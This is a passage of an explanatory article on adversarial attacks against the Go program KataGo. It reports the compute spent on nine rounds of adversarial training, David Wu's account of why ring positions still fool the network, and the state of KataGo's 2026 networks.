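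The improvement is large in ordinary games. If threatened rings come up in 1 game in 1,000, and KataGo goes from losing 97% of those games to losing 3%, it loses about 3 games in 100,000 to them instead of 97. Worst-case strength improves much less. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary's 97.3% win rate meant KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.946. The large-ring adversary still wins 75% of its games, so the lower bound falls only to 0.50.

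### More examples or a different kind of training

Tseng and colleagues see some reason to hope that training on more attacks would eventually be enough. Over their nine rounds, learning to defend took 282 V100 GPU-days, while finding the attacks took 5,114. If researchers could find attacks with less compute, the program could train against many more of them. One proposal, latent adversarial training, searches for changes to a network's internal activations that make it fail, without training a complete opponent each time.

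Wu has had success with concentrated training on other unusual positions. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, contains a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture at once, but capturing it too early loses a larger fight. In a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*, Wu says a normally trained program is "basically hopeless" at this problem. He trained KataGo on games that all started from that position. About halfway through a week of training, it began to find promising moves that he had not seen in earlier human analyses.

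But that result concerns a single starting position. Wu also spent a few months training a network only on the small 9 by 9 board, and the training included many positions that KataGo had misjudged. The network improved a lot, but he still found questionable evaluations in many side variations.

Rings pose many different problems. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some of the features that can change the right move: the size of the ring, whether it has a large eye, a small eye or none, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether a ko is involved. Even ten such features with three possibilities each would combine in 59,049 ways. Once an adversary finds a combination that works, it has little reason to explore the others, so each attack is likely to reveal only one or two of many flaws.

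This would matter less if the network could apply what it learned from one ring to the others. According to Wu, it learns ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well because self-play contains so many of them, but too little of this knowledge carries over to rings. For example, he says that an eye away from the edge of the board is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, but that this rule of thumb can fail on rings. People can also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

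On this view, self-play has to change. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or that aim more directly for a strategy nobody can exploit. DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego, takes the second approach. Stratego's game tree is far larger than Go's, so a game's size alone does not rule out such methods. But nobody has shown that they would remove the weakness with rings. Another option is to update the program while opponents are still looking for an exploit, much as Libratus updated itself overnight in poker.

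The nine rounds do not settle which view is right. All the adversaries used rings, and several learned only weak attacks before the team moved on, so the program trained on a small and fairly narrow set of examples. If more examples were removing the weakness, each new attack should become harder to find. The extra training for the nine adversaries took 238, 439, 273, 1,195, 862, 304, 491, 308 and 1,005 V100 days, with no steady rise. However, these figures are hard to compare because the team did not train every adversary to the same level of success.

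How hard it is to attack a repaired program also seems to depend on how much the program searches. After about 500 V100 days of training, the bamboo-joint adversary won over 60% of games against the repaired program at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the unrepaired network. When the repaired program used 4,096 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary hardly ever won. So far, training on more attacks has mainly helped when the program also searches a lot.

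### KataGo's networks in 2026

In his latest published assessment, an interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, which is encouraging for people who use it to study ordinary games. He also said that the underlying problem is "still unsolved", because some large rings with an unusual combination of features will still fool the network. The interview may have taken place well before it was published, since the interviewer describes the original attack as a year or two old.

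Since the last of these attacks, KataGo has added a much larger network, which began generating self-play games in April 2026, according to its training site. By then or soon after, volunteers had contributed more than 93 million training games, and the site recorded about 314,000 new games a week. If the original share of 0.08% still applied, roughly 250 of those weekly games would start from ring positions. The site's announcements do not mention rings, so the current share may be different.

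The project has also released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The claim is about ordinary analysis, and the announcement includes no test with rings. The transformer that Tseng's team trained was highly vulnerable, but it had not trained on ring positions, so its results do not carry over directly to KataGo's new networks. In other work that Tseng and colleagues cite, a network combining convolutional and transformer layers handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable.

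No independent team appears to have published an attack on any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. Tseng's team did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, because the team's modified version of the program could not run them. A useful test would train a new adversary against a 2026 network and measure how much computation the adversary needs to start winning. Replaying the known attacks would be a poor substitute, since KataGo has trained on positions from them.
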